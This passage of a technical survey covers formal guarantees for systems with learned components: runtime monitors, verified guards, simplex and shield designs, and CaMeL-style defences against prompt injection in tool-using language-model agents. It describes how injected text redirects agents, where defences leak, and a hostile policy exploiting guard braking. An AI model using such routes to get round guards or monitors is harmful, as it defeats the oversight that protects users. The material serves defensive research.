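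Dickson objects that a proof would need detailed and complete data about the current state of the world. Ammann replies that bounds on the data are often enough, and Mitsch and colleagues calculate the extra distance a robot must keep from obstacles when its position is uncertain. If the position measurement can be off by up to 10 centimetres, the robot must stay 10 centimetres further away, and the proof still holds. This answers Dickson where sensors have known error limits, but not for questions such as whether a molecule is toxic. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics can't answer that without facts about human cells, which people have to infer from data. A proof that depends on such facts also depends on the quality of the data.

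### Checking the model while the system runs

A system can check its model against new measurements as it runs. Platzer describes a method, ModelPlex, that derives this check from the dL model. The check tests whether any run of the model leads from one measurement to the next. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) writes this condition as ⟨program⟩(state = new measurement), where the angle brackets mean "after some possible run". KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, turns the condition into simple arithmetic in advance and proves that the arithmetic is correct.

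For the ball with c = 1, an earlier height and velocity x and v and a later x⁺ and v⁺ must satisfy:

2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)²

Suppose the ball hits the ground at 4.4 metres per second and leaves at 3.5. Its height is 0 both times, so the left side is 0, but the right side is about 7.1. The check fails even though the ball is still below its starting height, because it tests whether the model is right, not whether the ball is safe. This bounce would pass with the looser model, in which c can be anything from 0 to 1.

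These checks use exact real numbers, which computers can't process quickly. The tool VeriPhy translates them into machine code, supported by a chain of proofs in several theorem provers, with the verified compiler CakeML as the last step. The result is close to a verified stack that starts from a model of physical motion, and its monitor reports when the world no longer matches that model.

Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, applied the idea to Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars. The model covers the part of Autoware that steers the car towards the next point on a planned path. It replaces the real formulas for steering and acceleration with a free choice among all commands within certain limits, so Ishii did not have to verify Autoware's code. Ishii proved the model's properties in KeYmaera X, ran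 163 driving tasks on a map of Tokyo's Shinjuku district in each of two simulators, and checked between 2,000 and 2,800 stretches of driving per simulator against the model. The share that stayed within it depended on how close the car had to come to the target position and speed:

| Permitted error | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m and 0.8 m/s | 63.9% | 43.7% |
| 0.2 m and 0.2 m/s | 70.4% | 66.5% |
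| 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| 0.2 m and 3.2 m/s | 84.6% | 77.7% |
| 0.8 m and 0.8 m/s | 84.9% | 80.7% |

In the experiments, every stretch that stayed within the model reached its target. The theorem guarantees only that some sequence of commands would get the car there, not that Autoware will issue those commands.

Allowing errors larger than 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second made few more stretches fit the model, but weakened the guarantee considerably. With errors up to those limits, the theorem did not apply to about one stretch in six in the simple simulator and more than one in five in the detailed one. Many of these stretches failed the model's starting conditions. Others broke its limits later, for instance when the recorded acceleration occasionally reached 2.5 metres per second squared, above the model's limit of 1.5. This was an easy case, since the model contains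 no other road users and the car was simulated.

Monitors of this kind can also help improve a model before anyone relies on it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses ModelPlex on safety rules for self-driving cars to find where a simulation and the formal model disagree.

A monitor can show only that the world has matched the model so far. Someone who has walked slowly all day may suddenly run, and by the time the robot's sensors detect the change, the robot may be too close to stop. The monitor's warning is useful only if the system still has a safe action, and the original proof can't establish that it does, because the proof relied on the assumption that has just failed.

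### Composing models and learning them

An electrical grid or a warehouse is too large to model and verify in one piece. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) shows how to combine proofs about the parts. The ARIA-funded work covers several kinds of system, including physical ones whose proofs use Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from where it should be, and is chosen so that this distance can be proved to shrink over time.

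For example, let x be the number of degrees by which a room differs from its target temperature, and let a be the disturbance from outside. Suppose x changes at the rate a − x, and take x² as the Lyapunov function. Since 2ax ≤ a² + x²:

rate of change of x² = 2x(a − x) ≤ a² − x²

If a stays between −1 and 1, then x² falls whenever it is above 1, so in the long run the room stays within about 1 degree of its target. Suppose a second room is disturbed only by the first, so that its difference from its target, y, changes at the rate x − y. The bound proved for the first room then serves as the assumption in the proof for the second, and the same argument shows that the second room also settles within about 1 degree of its target.

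Capucci and Myers give a general rule for such connections. The guarantees of all the parts, together with the assumptions about the outside world, must imply what each part assumes about its inputs. For Lyapunov functions, enough margin must also remain after the parts are combined. If one room's model turns out to be wrong, engineers can replace it and recheck its connections without starting again. The rule doesn't make any part's model more accurate, though, and Capucci and Myers leave practical software to future work.

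Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes agents that learn a world model and verify their behaviour against it at the same time. The agent would estimate how far its model might be from reality in each region and update the estimate as it collects data. It would change its policy only if the new one were provably no worse under every model consistent with the data. In an unfamiliar place, a language model would write a new world model as a short program, and a checker such as Storm would test it against the specification. This is a research agenda, and Delgrange acknowledges that existing methods for safe policy changes need a great deal of data and don't scale to general environments. Storm also can't check whether the program describes the real place, so a policy proved safe in the program may still be unsafe there.

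Delgrange's example is a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified because the robot has too little data about it. Certifying it would require more data, and the robot would have to drive among the forklifts to collect that data.

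## What does a proof establish when one part is an unspecified learned component?

Suppose engineers have a sound model of the road and a rule that a car must never hit an obstacle. A trained network decides when to accelerate, and nobody has specified what it should decide. The engineers can still prove a theorem about the car if the theorem covers every network at once:

for every policy π: if a guard checks each action that π proposes, then every run the model allows is safe

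The seL4 proof leaves user programs unspecified, and a proof about a learning agent can treat the learned component the same way. The component gets the loosest possible specification, "output some action", which every network refines. Retraining the network can't invalidate such a proof, though it invalidates any certificate about particular weights.

### Why the policy drops out of the proof

The proof starts from a fallback, such as full braking. A state is recoverable if using the fallback from then on keeps the system safe forever. In each cycle, the guard computes which states the model allows after the proposed action. If all of them are recoverable and nothing unsafe can happen on the way, the guard passes the action on. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback.

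A system in a recoverable state will then still be in one after the next cycle. Either the guard has checked this, or the fallback is running, and the fallback never takes the system out of the recoverable states. Recoverability is therefore an invariant, and the argument for it doesn't depend on how the policy chose its action.

Besides a sound model and a correct guard, the theorem has three conditions:

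- the guard receives the part of the state that matters, with a known limit on the error;
- the system starts in a recoverable state, and the fallback works as modelled;
- the policy can't bypass the guard or change it.

### A braking example

A car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the guard runs every 0.1 seconds. At speed v the car needs v²/10 metres to stop, so a state is recoverable if the obstacle is at least that far away. At 20 m/s this is 40 metres. To allow one more cycle of full acceleration, the guard needs more room:

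    distance covered in the cycle:   20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m
    speed afterwards:                20 + 2 × 0.1 = 20.2 m/s
    braking distance at that speed:  20.2²/10 ≈ 40.80 m
    total:                           42.81 m

The guard therefore allows full acceleration only if the obstacle is more than about 42.8 metres away, whatever the policy. Suppose the network proposes full acceleration at 43 metres and again one cycle later. The guard allows the first request, which leaves the car 40.99 metres from the obstacle at 20.2 m/s. A second cycle of acceleration would need 43.6 metres, so the guard brakes. If it keeps braking, the car stops about 19 centimetres short of the obstacle.

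The guarantee fails if any of its conditions fails. If the distance sensor reads 1 metre too high, the car accelerates when the obstacle is really 42 metres away, and hits it at nearly 3 m/s. Adding the largest possible sensor error to the threshold would prevent this. If rain reduces the braking to 4 m/s², a car that accelerates at 43 metres hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The threshold would need to be 53 metres. If an obstacle first appears 30 metres ahead, the car hits it at 10 m/s even if it brakes at once. This last case doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only runs that start in a recoverable state.

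The remaining condition is that the software must prevent the network from sending commands straight to the motor or overwriting the threshold in the guard's memory. If the network can do either, the guard no longer limits its behavior.

### Isolation in the HACMS helicopter

A verified kernel can stop one program from interfering with another. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes the best-known demonstration, which was part of HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In 2013 DARPA hired professional penetration testers to attack Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. They gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere they chose.

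The helicopter's flight computer flies it, and its mission computer handles the camera and the link to the ground. The mission computer originally ran everything as one application on Linux. Boeing's engineers moved this application into a virtual machine on top of seL4, then rewrote its critical parts, such as the cryptography that authenticates commands, as separate programs. They left the camera and Wi-Fi software in a Linux virtual machine and assumed that attackers would take it over.

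seL4 enforces the boundaries between these parts, but only if someone sets up its permissions correctly, and a system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and permissions. A tool therefore generates the set-up from a diagram of the components, together with a proof that the two match.

For the next test, the attackers got all the code and documentation, and full administrator rights inside the camera's virtual machine. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona with a safety pilot on board. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the helicopter's safe operation, and the pilot never touched the controls.

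This is strong evidence for the design, though no single theorem covers the helicopter. Klein and colleagues say that the connection between the kernel proofs and the security of the whole system is still informal. The contained software was ordinary code rather than a learned component, but this makes little difference because seL4's theorems hold for whatever runs inside the virtual machine, including a trained network.

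Isolation is enough for a component that should not steer, such as a camera. A network that does steer needs a channel to the controls, and the kernel will deliver its bad commands along with its good ones. That channel therefore needs a guard that checks each command before it reaches the controls.

### Simplex designs

Braking is an easy fallback for a car because a stationary car stays safe in the model, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Since the 1990s, engineers have handled such systems with the simplex architecture, in which an unverified advanced controller normally runs the system. A verified decision module switches to a verified baseline controller before the system reaches a state from which the baseline couldn't recover. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) extends this to systems with many components, where each component's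 switching rules depend on stated assumptions about its surroundings.

The difficulty is to verify the baseline controller. For systems with complicated motion there is no direct method for building one that is provably safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the requirement by having the decision module keep a safe plan in storage. In each cycle:

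1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The baseline controller extends it into a complete plan that begins with that action.
3. The decision module tests the plan against the model. If the plan stays safe for ever, it replaces the stored plan.
4. The system carries out the next action of the stored plan.

If the first stored plan is safe and the decision module accepts only safe plans, the system is safe "regardless of the outputs" of both controllers. The proof is by induction, because a safe plan can be replaced only by another safe plan. If testing a new plan takes too long, the system continues with the old plan.

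Ammann's short look-ahead, in which the verifier checks only a couple of steps, works because of this stored plan. The verifier needs to check the advanced controller's action only for the next moment, but the plan that follows that action has to be safe indefinitely.

Mehmood and colleagues tried the design on simulated F-16 fighters that all fly towards the centre of a circle. Their baseline controller used the ACAS Xu networks, which were intended for pairs of aircraft. The first stored plan was for every aircraft to circle clockwise for ever. A later plan counted as safe if it ended with the aircraft flying almost level and moving apart. The decision module required a separation of at least 1,500 feet:

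| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, black-box simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own, but they pushed the aircraft much further off course than necessary. The guard intervened only as much as the 1,500-foot rule required.

These results assume a model without disturbances, in which one simulation is enough to test a plan. With disturbances, the decision module must calculate every state the system might reach. This calculation took about 2 milliseconds for seven simple robots, but Mehmood and colleagues called it intractable for large systems with complicated motion.

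Even plain simulation may be too slow. On a laptop, it ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. At that rate, simulating a 60-second plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the controllers decide every 2 seconds. The aircraft would stay safe, but the advanced controller's proposals would rarely take effect.

### Shields for agents that are still learning

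A guard is especially useful during training, when an agent tries actions to find out what they do. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a guard, which they call a shield, before training begins.

An algorithm computes the shield by solving a game between the agent and its environment. In each turn, the environment makes any move that a rough model of it allows, and then the agent acts. The agent loses if it ever breaks the safety rule. The algorithm finds all the states from which the agent can avoid ever losing, and the shield blocks every action that might lead out of them.

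One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank with an inlet valve. Each second, between 1 and 2 litres flow in when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out whether it is open or closed. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield doesn't let the agent open the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the tank to 100.

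The agent's task is to save energy, and nobody knows how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The shield doesn't need this information, because its model contains only what matters for safety. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation.

If the real tank does something the model rules out, such as filling at 3 litres a second, the guarantee no longer holds. The shield may also have to stay on after training. If it replaces unsafe actions with safe ones without signalling this to the agent, the agent has no reason to learn to avoid them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports experiments with agents that observe only part of the state. Only the shielded agents never broke the rule. Some agents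 kept performing well after the researchers gradually removed the shield, but no theorem guaranteed their safety after that.

Shields have become much easier to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model from a small grid world and computes the shield once, before training. The user doesn't have to write or inspect the model. This works because the grid world is a program whose exact rules are available, so a model of a street can't be generated in the same way.

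In one of these worlds the floor is slippery, so the shield uses a threshold on the probability of ending up in lava. A threshold on each action doesn't by itself limit the risk of a whole run, because small risks add up over many actions, just as model errors do.

### VeriPhy: from physics to machine code

The F-16 and tank proofs are about designs. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, carry a guarantee of this kind down to the binary. Their main example is a small robot that drives towards an obstacle. If V is its top speed and ε the longest time between two decisions, it may choose any speed up to V when the obstacle is at least εV away, and otherwise it must stop. The chain has four links:

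1. In KeYmaera X, they prove that a robot that follows this rule never drives into the obstacle.
2. VeriPhy turns the rule into a guard around an arbitrary controller, with a proof that the guarded robot is safe too.
3. It replaces real numbers with intervals of 32-bit integers. A comparison can now come out true, false or unknown, and the guard treats unknown as false. A proof in Isabelle/HOL shows that the guard never accepts an action that exact arithmetic would reject.
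4. The verified compiler CakeML produces the machine code.

The rule requires 5.5 centimetres of clearance at the robot's top speed of 25 centimetres a second, with up to 0.22 seconds between decisions. Bohrer and colleagues tested a deliberately faulty controller that sped up near the obstacle. The guard took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it.

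This is the closest thing to a verified stack with an unspecified component. Its trusted base is larger than seL4's in some respects. It includes the drivers for the sensor and motors, a solver for real arithmetic, and definitions that the team translated by hand from one theorem prover to another. It also includes the assumption that the untrusted controller can't access the guard's memory, which seL4 can enforce.

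The guarantee covers only what the model describes, which is a robot that changes speed almost instantly and accounts only for the distance ahead. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes later work that supports a wider range of models, including ground robots that follow a series of waypoints.

### When a network supplies the guard's measurements

VeriPhy's robot measures distance with a laser. If a camera and a neural network supply the distance instead, the network becomes part of the guard's trusted base, and the theorem no longer holds for every network. A network that always reports 100 metres will let the robot accelerate into a wall. The proof therefore needs some fact about how accurate the network is.

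Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, measured that accuracy for TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental network for keeping an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. They removed the camera and the network from their model and put a table of error rates in their place, based on 11,108 labelled images. For the aircraft's heading, which they divided into three bands, the table is:

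| True band | Network reports 0 | Network reports 1 | Network reports 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

At each step the model draws an estimate at random from the row for the true heading, the controller steers by that estimate, and the aircraft moves. A second table covers the distance from the centreline. A program called PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft ever strays more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees. The size of the tables depends on the number of bands, not the number of weights in the network, so the method works for large networks as well as small ones.

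The result is a probability for one network, and the table used to calculate it comes from a sample. The network never mistook band 1 for band 2 in 2,101 images of band 1, but the true rate could still be about 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues allow for this by calculating a confidence interval for the final probability. Like the held-out bound, their result also depends on the assumption that the images in service come from the same fixed distribution as the test images.

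The model also draws the error at each step independently, although real errors may be related. In the braking example, suppose a camera network misses obstacles in 1% of frames. Raising the guard's threshold from 42.8 to 51.4 metres leaves room for three missed frames in a row. If misses are independent, the chance that the network misses an obstacle in four given frames is one in 100 million. But if the network misses the same one pedestrian in a hundred in every frame, perhaps because of a dark coat, the chance is 1%, and the extra distance doesn't help.

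*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* reduces this problem for TaxiNet by measuring error rates separately for bright and dark images. A single table of error rates for all images treats the lighting as if it were chosen again at every step. Separate tables let the analysis cover an aircraft that taxis in the dark the whole way, though it would still leave out errors that share some other cause.

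Another way to make the network more reliable is to reject images it is likely to misread. Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules from TaxiNet to do this, and 82.1% of images passed. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures it stops or switches to a safe mode. If failures were independent, three images would all fail about 0.6% of the time, but in fog every image might fail.

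Păsăreanu and Mangal's other taxiing study uses the weakest assumption A instead of measured probabilities. Its theorem holds for every network that satisfies A, but proving that a particular network does so remains infeasible.

### Verified properties in an unsafe system

A proof about the network alone may not remove the need to analyse the whole system. For example, one property that Katz and colleagues proved of ACAS Xu networks is that the aircraft must turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, but this doesn't establish that turning avoids the intruder.

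In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the closed loop (the aircraft and the networks together) avoids collisions. They simplified the task by assuming that sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows advice instantly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude.

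Bak and Tran's method rounds the state to a grid before passing it to a network, so every state in a grid cell gets the same advice. It divides all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups and works backwards from each, one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states from which the networks' advice leads to the later ones. Every encounter begins with the aircraft out of range of each other, so if the search reaches such a state, the rounded system is unsafe. Bak and Tran then replay the encounter with the original networks, without rounding.

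Bak and Tran usually found a real collision within a minute. In one, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft from far away, and the networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but by then it is too late. In another, the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path and would have avoided a collision without the system, but the networks turn it back. In a third, the advice switches from a weak left to a strong right a few seconds before impact, when the angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran suspect that the cause is this abrupt change in the input, which occurs although the aircraft barely move.

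Random testing is much worse at finding such cases. A batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters produced 17 collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, it took about 14 batches to find one collision.

They obtained a proof for a restricted case, where the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and applies to the system with rounding, so engineers could use it if they included the rounding in the deployed system. The size of the networks hardly matters, because the method only has to run them. At 964 feet per second, however, the original networks can cause a collision.

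This result shows that a list of true properties can leave out the one people care about. It doesn't show that the final ACAS Xu is unsafe, because these networks were an early prototype. In the F-16 study, which used the same kind of networks, the simulated aircraft stayed apart because the theorem was about separation and assumed nothing about the networks.

### Usefulness, aims and other harms

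The guard's theorem holds for every policy, including the worst one. This makes it very robust but also limits what it can guarantee. One possible policy always brakes, so the theorem can't imply that the car will ever arrive.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes an office robot that must keep visiting two offices, visit the break room at least once, and never enter the conference room when it is busy. A guard that blocks actions can enforce the conference room rule but not the visits, because a robot that stands still fails to make them without doing anything the guard could block. A fallback could make the visits itself, but then people would rely on it for the work as well as for safety.

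Mehmood and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the advanced controller keeps full control if every action it proposes leaves a safe plan available, the baseline controller always finds such a plan, and the decision module always accepts it. Ordinary testing is needed to determine whether the advanced controller does anything useful with that control.

The theorem holds whether the policy tries to help or to do damage, so proving it gives no evidence about which kind of policy the network is. Ammann accepts this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, writing that the approach is about containing an advanced AI and isn't concerned with guiding its goals or intentions. Containment may be enough for a car whose only harmful act is to hit something ahead. The more kinds of harm a system can do, the more its owners depend on having listed them all.

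Even the car can do harm that the rule doesn't cover. Suppose a lorry is following closely. A policy can accelerate towards an obstacle until the guard brakes hard, and the lorry then hits the car from behind. The car never touches the obstacle, so the theorem still holds. A badly trained network might cause this crash by accident, and a hostile one could use the guard's braking to cause it deliberately.

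Once the engineers have thought of the lorry, they can add it to the model and the rule, but each addition leaves fewer recoverable states. If the lorry limits the car's braking to 2 m/s², the guard must forbid full acceleration within about 104 metres of an obstacle, compared with 42.8 metres before.

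## Does this approach extend to agents that use language and software tools?

An agent built on a language model acts by sending text to other programs. It might email someone, run code or query a database, each through a tool call such as `send_email(to, subject, body)`. In some ways, guarding these calls is easier than guarding a car's actions. The software fixes which calls are possible, the guard receives the exact text of each one, and no call runs until the guard passes it on. It is harder to predict what happens after a person reads the email, because there is no specification of how people respond.

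### Rules about a call and rules about its meaning

Suppose a company's agent reads customer records from a database and emails customers about unpaid bills. The company wants each customer's data to go only to that customer and no email to mislead anyone.

A guard can enforce the rule about data exactly:

for every record r whose data reached the email: recipient = address in r

The guard needs a reliable account of which records the text drew on, but it doesn't have to understand the text.

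The rule against misleading people can't be replaced by a rule about who receives an email and which records it draws on. Suppose the agent writes, "Customers who ignore this notice can lose their service." The contract allows the company to cut off service, but it has never done so. Whether the sentence misleads a customer depends on what the customer already knows and infers from it. Another email could have the same recipient and draw on the same record without misleading anyone.

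Other rules divide in the same way:

| A guard can decide from the call and its data | Depends on meaning or consequences |
|---|---|
| The agent reads only the billing table | It reads a record for a good reason |
| A refund is at most £50 | The customer deserves the refund |
| A program has the right types and uses only one folder | The program does what the user had in mind |
| The reply is one of five approved letters | The reply is good advice |

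Engineers can sometimes replace a rule about what the agent's text means with one a guard can check, by giving the agent fewer options. For example, if the agent only picks one of five approved letters and ordinary software fills in the name and balance, people can read all five letters in advance. But the company then gets little benefit from the model's ability to write.

### How CaMeL separates plans from data

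A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so an instruction hidden in a customer's record might redirect the agent, an attack called prompt injection. Developers can train models to resist it or filter the text first, but neither guarantees protection. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, which limits what injected text can do even if it fools a model.

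Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, explain that CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planner sees the user's request but no outside data, and it writes a short program. A quarantined model reads outside data but can't call tools. If the user asks for a summary of customer 417's complaint to go to the manager, the program might be:

    record  = read_database(417)
    summary = quarantined_model("Summarise the complaint", record)
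    send_email(to = "manager@firm.example", body = summary)

An ordinary interpreter runs the program and keeps the record and summary in variables that the planner never sees. A hidden instruction can distort the summary, but it can't add a second email, because the planner finished the program before any model read the record. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity. An agent has it if every run follows a plan determined only by the user's request and other trusted information.

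Control-flow integrity doesn't stop bad data from entering a legitimate tool call. If a program takes an email recipient's address from a record, whoever wrote the record chooses who gets the email. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, carries the labels over to anything computed from that value, and checks them at each tool call. A policy might allow a payment only if the recipient's details came from a trusted source.

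These checks make the agent less useful. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks with and without injected instructions. They ran 16 tasks three times each with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs without the label checks and 18 with them. With another model, the number fell from 34 to 18. The checks worked, since no attack succeeded in the 231 attacked GPT-5.2 runs that finished. But some tasks require what the policy forbids, such as making a payment according to instructions in a file.

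Separating the models provides much of the protection by itself. In 97 of the benchmark's 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call or file access that a plan for the user's task would never include.

### Guarantees that hold for any language model

CaMeL came without a proof that its labels catch every forbidden flow of data, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in its tracking. They designed a small programming language, LLMbda, that labels every value, including conversations with a model and any code the model writes. They then proved a noninterference theorem in Lean about the interpreter that runs it. In outline:

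if inputs x and x′ differ only in secrets, then each public result has the same probability for both

Like seL4's confidentiality theorem, this compares pairs of runs. It compares probabilities because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. The probabilities are exactly equal only if every run finishes, since a secret may affect whether a run is blocked by the interpreter or continues forever. If 4% of runs on x and 6% of runs on x′ fail to finish, the probability of a public result can differ by at most 6 percentage points.

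The theorem holds however the model chooses its replies, just as the theorem about the guarded car held for every policy. Its trusted base includes the labels on incoming data and the checks in the tools, so it doesn't protect a secret that someone labels as public.

Garby and colleagues also built an agent in LLMbda. With label tracking always on, it completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2. One reason is that its plans can "endorse" an untrusted value, or mark it as trusted. If the quarantined model sorts an email into one of eight categories and the plan endorses the result, the email's author can influence the rest of the run by at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Endorsing free text has no such limit. Endorsement weakens the protection against untrusted data, but a further theorem shows that it can't expose secrets.

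Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both times, the user had told the agent to make a payment based on a file's contents, which the attacker had replaced. The labels didn't prevent this because they record where an instruction came from, not whether it is honest. Removing endorsement stops this attack but also makes some legitimate tasks fail. Without it, one model completed 30 runs instead of 36.

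### Checking the plan before it runs

When an agent writes its plan as a program, other software can analyse the whole plan before any tool runs. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), a type checker rejects programs that break rules about access or data flow. Garby and colleagues report that turning on that system's policies cut the number of tasks completed in AgentDojo's Slack section from 15 to 8 out of 21, so CaMeL is not the only system to lose usefulness.

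Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, translate a CaMeL plan into a finite state machine and use a model checker to examine every path through it. For the email agent, a rule could be:

AG(agent calls send_email → recipient is trusted)

AG means "at every point on every path". If the plan gets the address from the quarantined model, the checker returns a path that breaks the rule, and the planner can try again. The state machine allows a loop to run any number of times, so it can include paths the plan would never take, and the checker may reject some safe plans. Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies this way. The others depend on facts that are unknown until the plan runs, such as who has access to a shared file.

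Given a complete plan, a checker can also confirm that a required action will happen, which a guard that only blocks actions can't do. For example, it can reject a plan that opens a security ticket and never resolves it or passes it on. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven faulty plans for a security analyst's agent. Their checker caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one.

Their system can also derive rules from the user's request. A language model chooses from a fixed list of rule types, such as "b only after a", and ordinary code turns its choices into formulas. This prevents malformed rules, but the model may still choose a rule the user didn't want or leave one out. A plan can also follow every rule without doing what the user asked. In a test with a small model, 22 of 97 AgentDojo tasks failed this way under both CaMeL and CaMeLoT.

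### Agents that call other agents or use a screen

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that when agents hand parts of their tasks to one another, the system can lose control-flow integrity even if every agent runs CaMeL. Each agent trusts the requests it receives, so if one agent includes untrusted database text in a request, the agent receiving it treats that text as a trusted instruction. The two agents' specifications therefore conflict over whether the text passed between them is data or a command.

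Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps labels attached to the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

Other agents operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out that `send_email` has a clear meaning, but `click(x, y)` may log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen. A guard that receives only the coordinates can't distinguish between these actions.

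Foerster and colleagues had the planner write out in advance what to do for each screen it might encounter. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 for AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. Injected text can't add steps to such a plan, but a fake button can cause the model to misread the screen and send the agent down the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues expect any defence against this to be probabilistic, so their guarantee covers the plan but not the reading of the screen. Păsăreanu and colleagues had a similar problem with the taxiing aircraft, whose safety depended on a network that read camera images.

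### When a language model writes the specification

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn a request into rules that software can check. The model breaks the request into small factual questions and answers them from a record of what the agent did. Ordinary code reads prices and dates directly where it can. The system then writes the rules in Dafny, a language for verified programs, and the solver Z3 checks whether the facts satisfy them.

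In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800. If the user flies, the hotel booking must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on 16 March, and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. FormalJudge checks:

    cost:    450 + 300 ≤ 800                  true
    dates:   if flying, check-in ≥ arrival    false, since 15 March < 16 March

FormalJudge correctly rejects the trip, but its rule about dates is weaker than the user's. The rule would accept a booking starting on 20 March, which leaves the user without a room for four nights. The solver would correctly report that this booking satisfies the formula, because the mistake is in the translation of the user's request into the formula.

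FormalJudge therefore still relies on a language model, without proof that its output is correct, to turn the request into rules and to extract facts from the record. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to these two steps. They report an average improvement of 16.6% over methods in which a language model judges the agent's behaviour directly. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 97%, depending on the benchmark and the agent. They measured accuracy against the majority vote of three language models, including the one used in FormalJudge, so a mistake those models share would count as a correct answer.

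FormalJudge helps catch errors, especially when a request combines several conditions. But its verdict doesn't prove that the agent did what the user wanted, because it depends on a language model interpreting the request correctly.

### Answers that carry their own proof

Sometimes the task has an exact definition, and the agent can supply a proof with its answer. It might write a program and prove that the program meets a specification, or state a theorem and give a proof that Lean can check. This is translation validation with a trained model in place of the compiler. Nobody needs a specification of the model, because the checker examines only the model's output.

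Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, study this arrangement in general. Their experiment uses a transformer that Amit and colleagues trained to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the result. Suppose a model says that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. It can prove this by also giving the numbers −1 and 3:

(−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6

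The checker confirms that the sum is correct and that 6 divides both numbers. Any other common divisor must divide the left side, so it must also divide 6 and can't be larger. If the model wrongly answers 3, no pair of whole numbers will make the sum equal 3.

In general, the checker may ask the model a series of questions, with some randomness. Amit and colleagues require people to design the checker and prove that it is sound:

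for every prover, every input x and every wrong answer y: P(checker accepts y) ≤ s

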